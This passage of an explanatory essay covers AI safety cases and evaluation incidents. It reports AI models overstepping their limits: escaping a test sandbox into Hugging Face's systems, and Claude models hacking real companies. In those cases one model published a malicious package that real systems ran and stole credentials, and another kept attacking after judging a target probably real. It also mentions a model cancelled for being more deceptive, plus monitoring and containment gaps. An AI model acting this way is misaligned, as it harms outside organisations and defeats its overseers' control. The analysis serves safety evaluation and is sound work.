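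Most of this evidence is measurement, such as counting how many staged escape attempts a monitor catches. As with human attackers, the count doesn't limit how often a model could succeed with a new kind of attempt. The final step is explicitly a judgement by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, who have to approve the run. Staff can record their dissent.

Critics object that such a safety case depends on a list of worrying scenarios. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* argues that no such list can be comprehensive, especially for a system that surpasses people in unprecedented ways. Zvi Mowshowitz has the same worry about OpenAI's guidelines. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, he thinks that following all of them would be a great improvement but wouldn't amount to a safety case for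 a sufficiently advanced system. Aviation engineers can't prove that their lists of hazards are complete either, but they can check them against decades of accident reports, and an aircraft won't search for hazards they left out, as an advanced AI system might.

Incomplete evidence can be a good reason to stop a release, because rejecting a model takes much less evidence than showing that it is safe. That same September, OpenAI cancelled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases as a process and required models to pass a safety review before moving from research to employee use, and again before public release.

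### A test network that was online

The evaluations that supply this evidence also need safety arguments. In 2026 Anthropic and an outside partner, Irregular, tested whether Claude models could break into simulated computer networks and find a hidden piece of data. To measure the models' full ability, they switched off the safeguards that block hacking in the released versions. The test machines were connected to the internet because of a configuration error that neither company knew about. Switching off the safeguards had seemed safe because the machines were supposed to be offline, and the models had been told they were.

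On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its test runs and found six, in three incidents, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations.

- Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In four runs it attacked the real company, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.
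- Claude Mythos 5 found fictional instructions that told new employees to install a software package which didn't exist. It published a malicious package under that name on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that one of them belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude stole and used.
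- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 online targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the system was real and had nothing to do with the exercise.

*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Anthropic considered the breaches closer to an "operational failure" than a failure of alignment, because the models had false information about their surroundings. That fairly describes much of what happened, but it doesn't fully excuse Opus 4.7, which kept attacking after concluding that the system was probably real. In two of its four runs, it decided that the real company must be an intended part of the test.

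The configuration error defeated two defences at once. It connected the models to the internet, and it made their instructions false, so they had less reason to hold back when they came across a real system. Treating the network barrier and the model's own restraint as independent would therefore have overestimated their combined protection, as with two driving systems blinded by the same spray. The safeguards on the released models would have been a further defence, but the test was designed to run without them. Monitoring came too late, as Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) dates the earliest cases to April, and Anthropic found the first evidence on 23 July. Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed the intrusion.

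A misconfigured test environment weakens a safety argument just as an inaccurate world model weakens a proof. If one test environment in a hundred is misconfigured, the guaranteed limit on the chance of harm can't fall below 1%, however strong the evidence about isolated networks is.

Reading a sample of transcripts would probably have missed the problem too. A random 1,000 of the 141,006 runs had a 96% chance of including none of the six. But before the first run, the developer could have found the live connection with a short program that tried to open an outside web page from each test machine. Both companies had treated it as known that the machines were offline.

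This check would not have protected OpenAI, whose models escaped through a previously unknown vulnerability. The barrier existed but was weaker than the argument assumed. OpenAI now has its strongest models attack its containment continuously, and says the incident showed why it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a third incident, which did not involve a failure of isolation. In a test by AISI, Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and took unauthorised actions on live systems.

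Anthropic has since hired METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate its incidents independently, with access to transcripts and staff. A wider search found a fourth incident. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, all four took place in evaluations built by the same partner. Even many uneventful runs in environments built by others were therefore poor evidence about that partner's machines.
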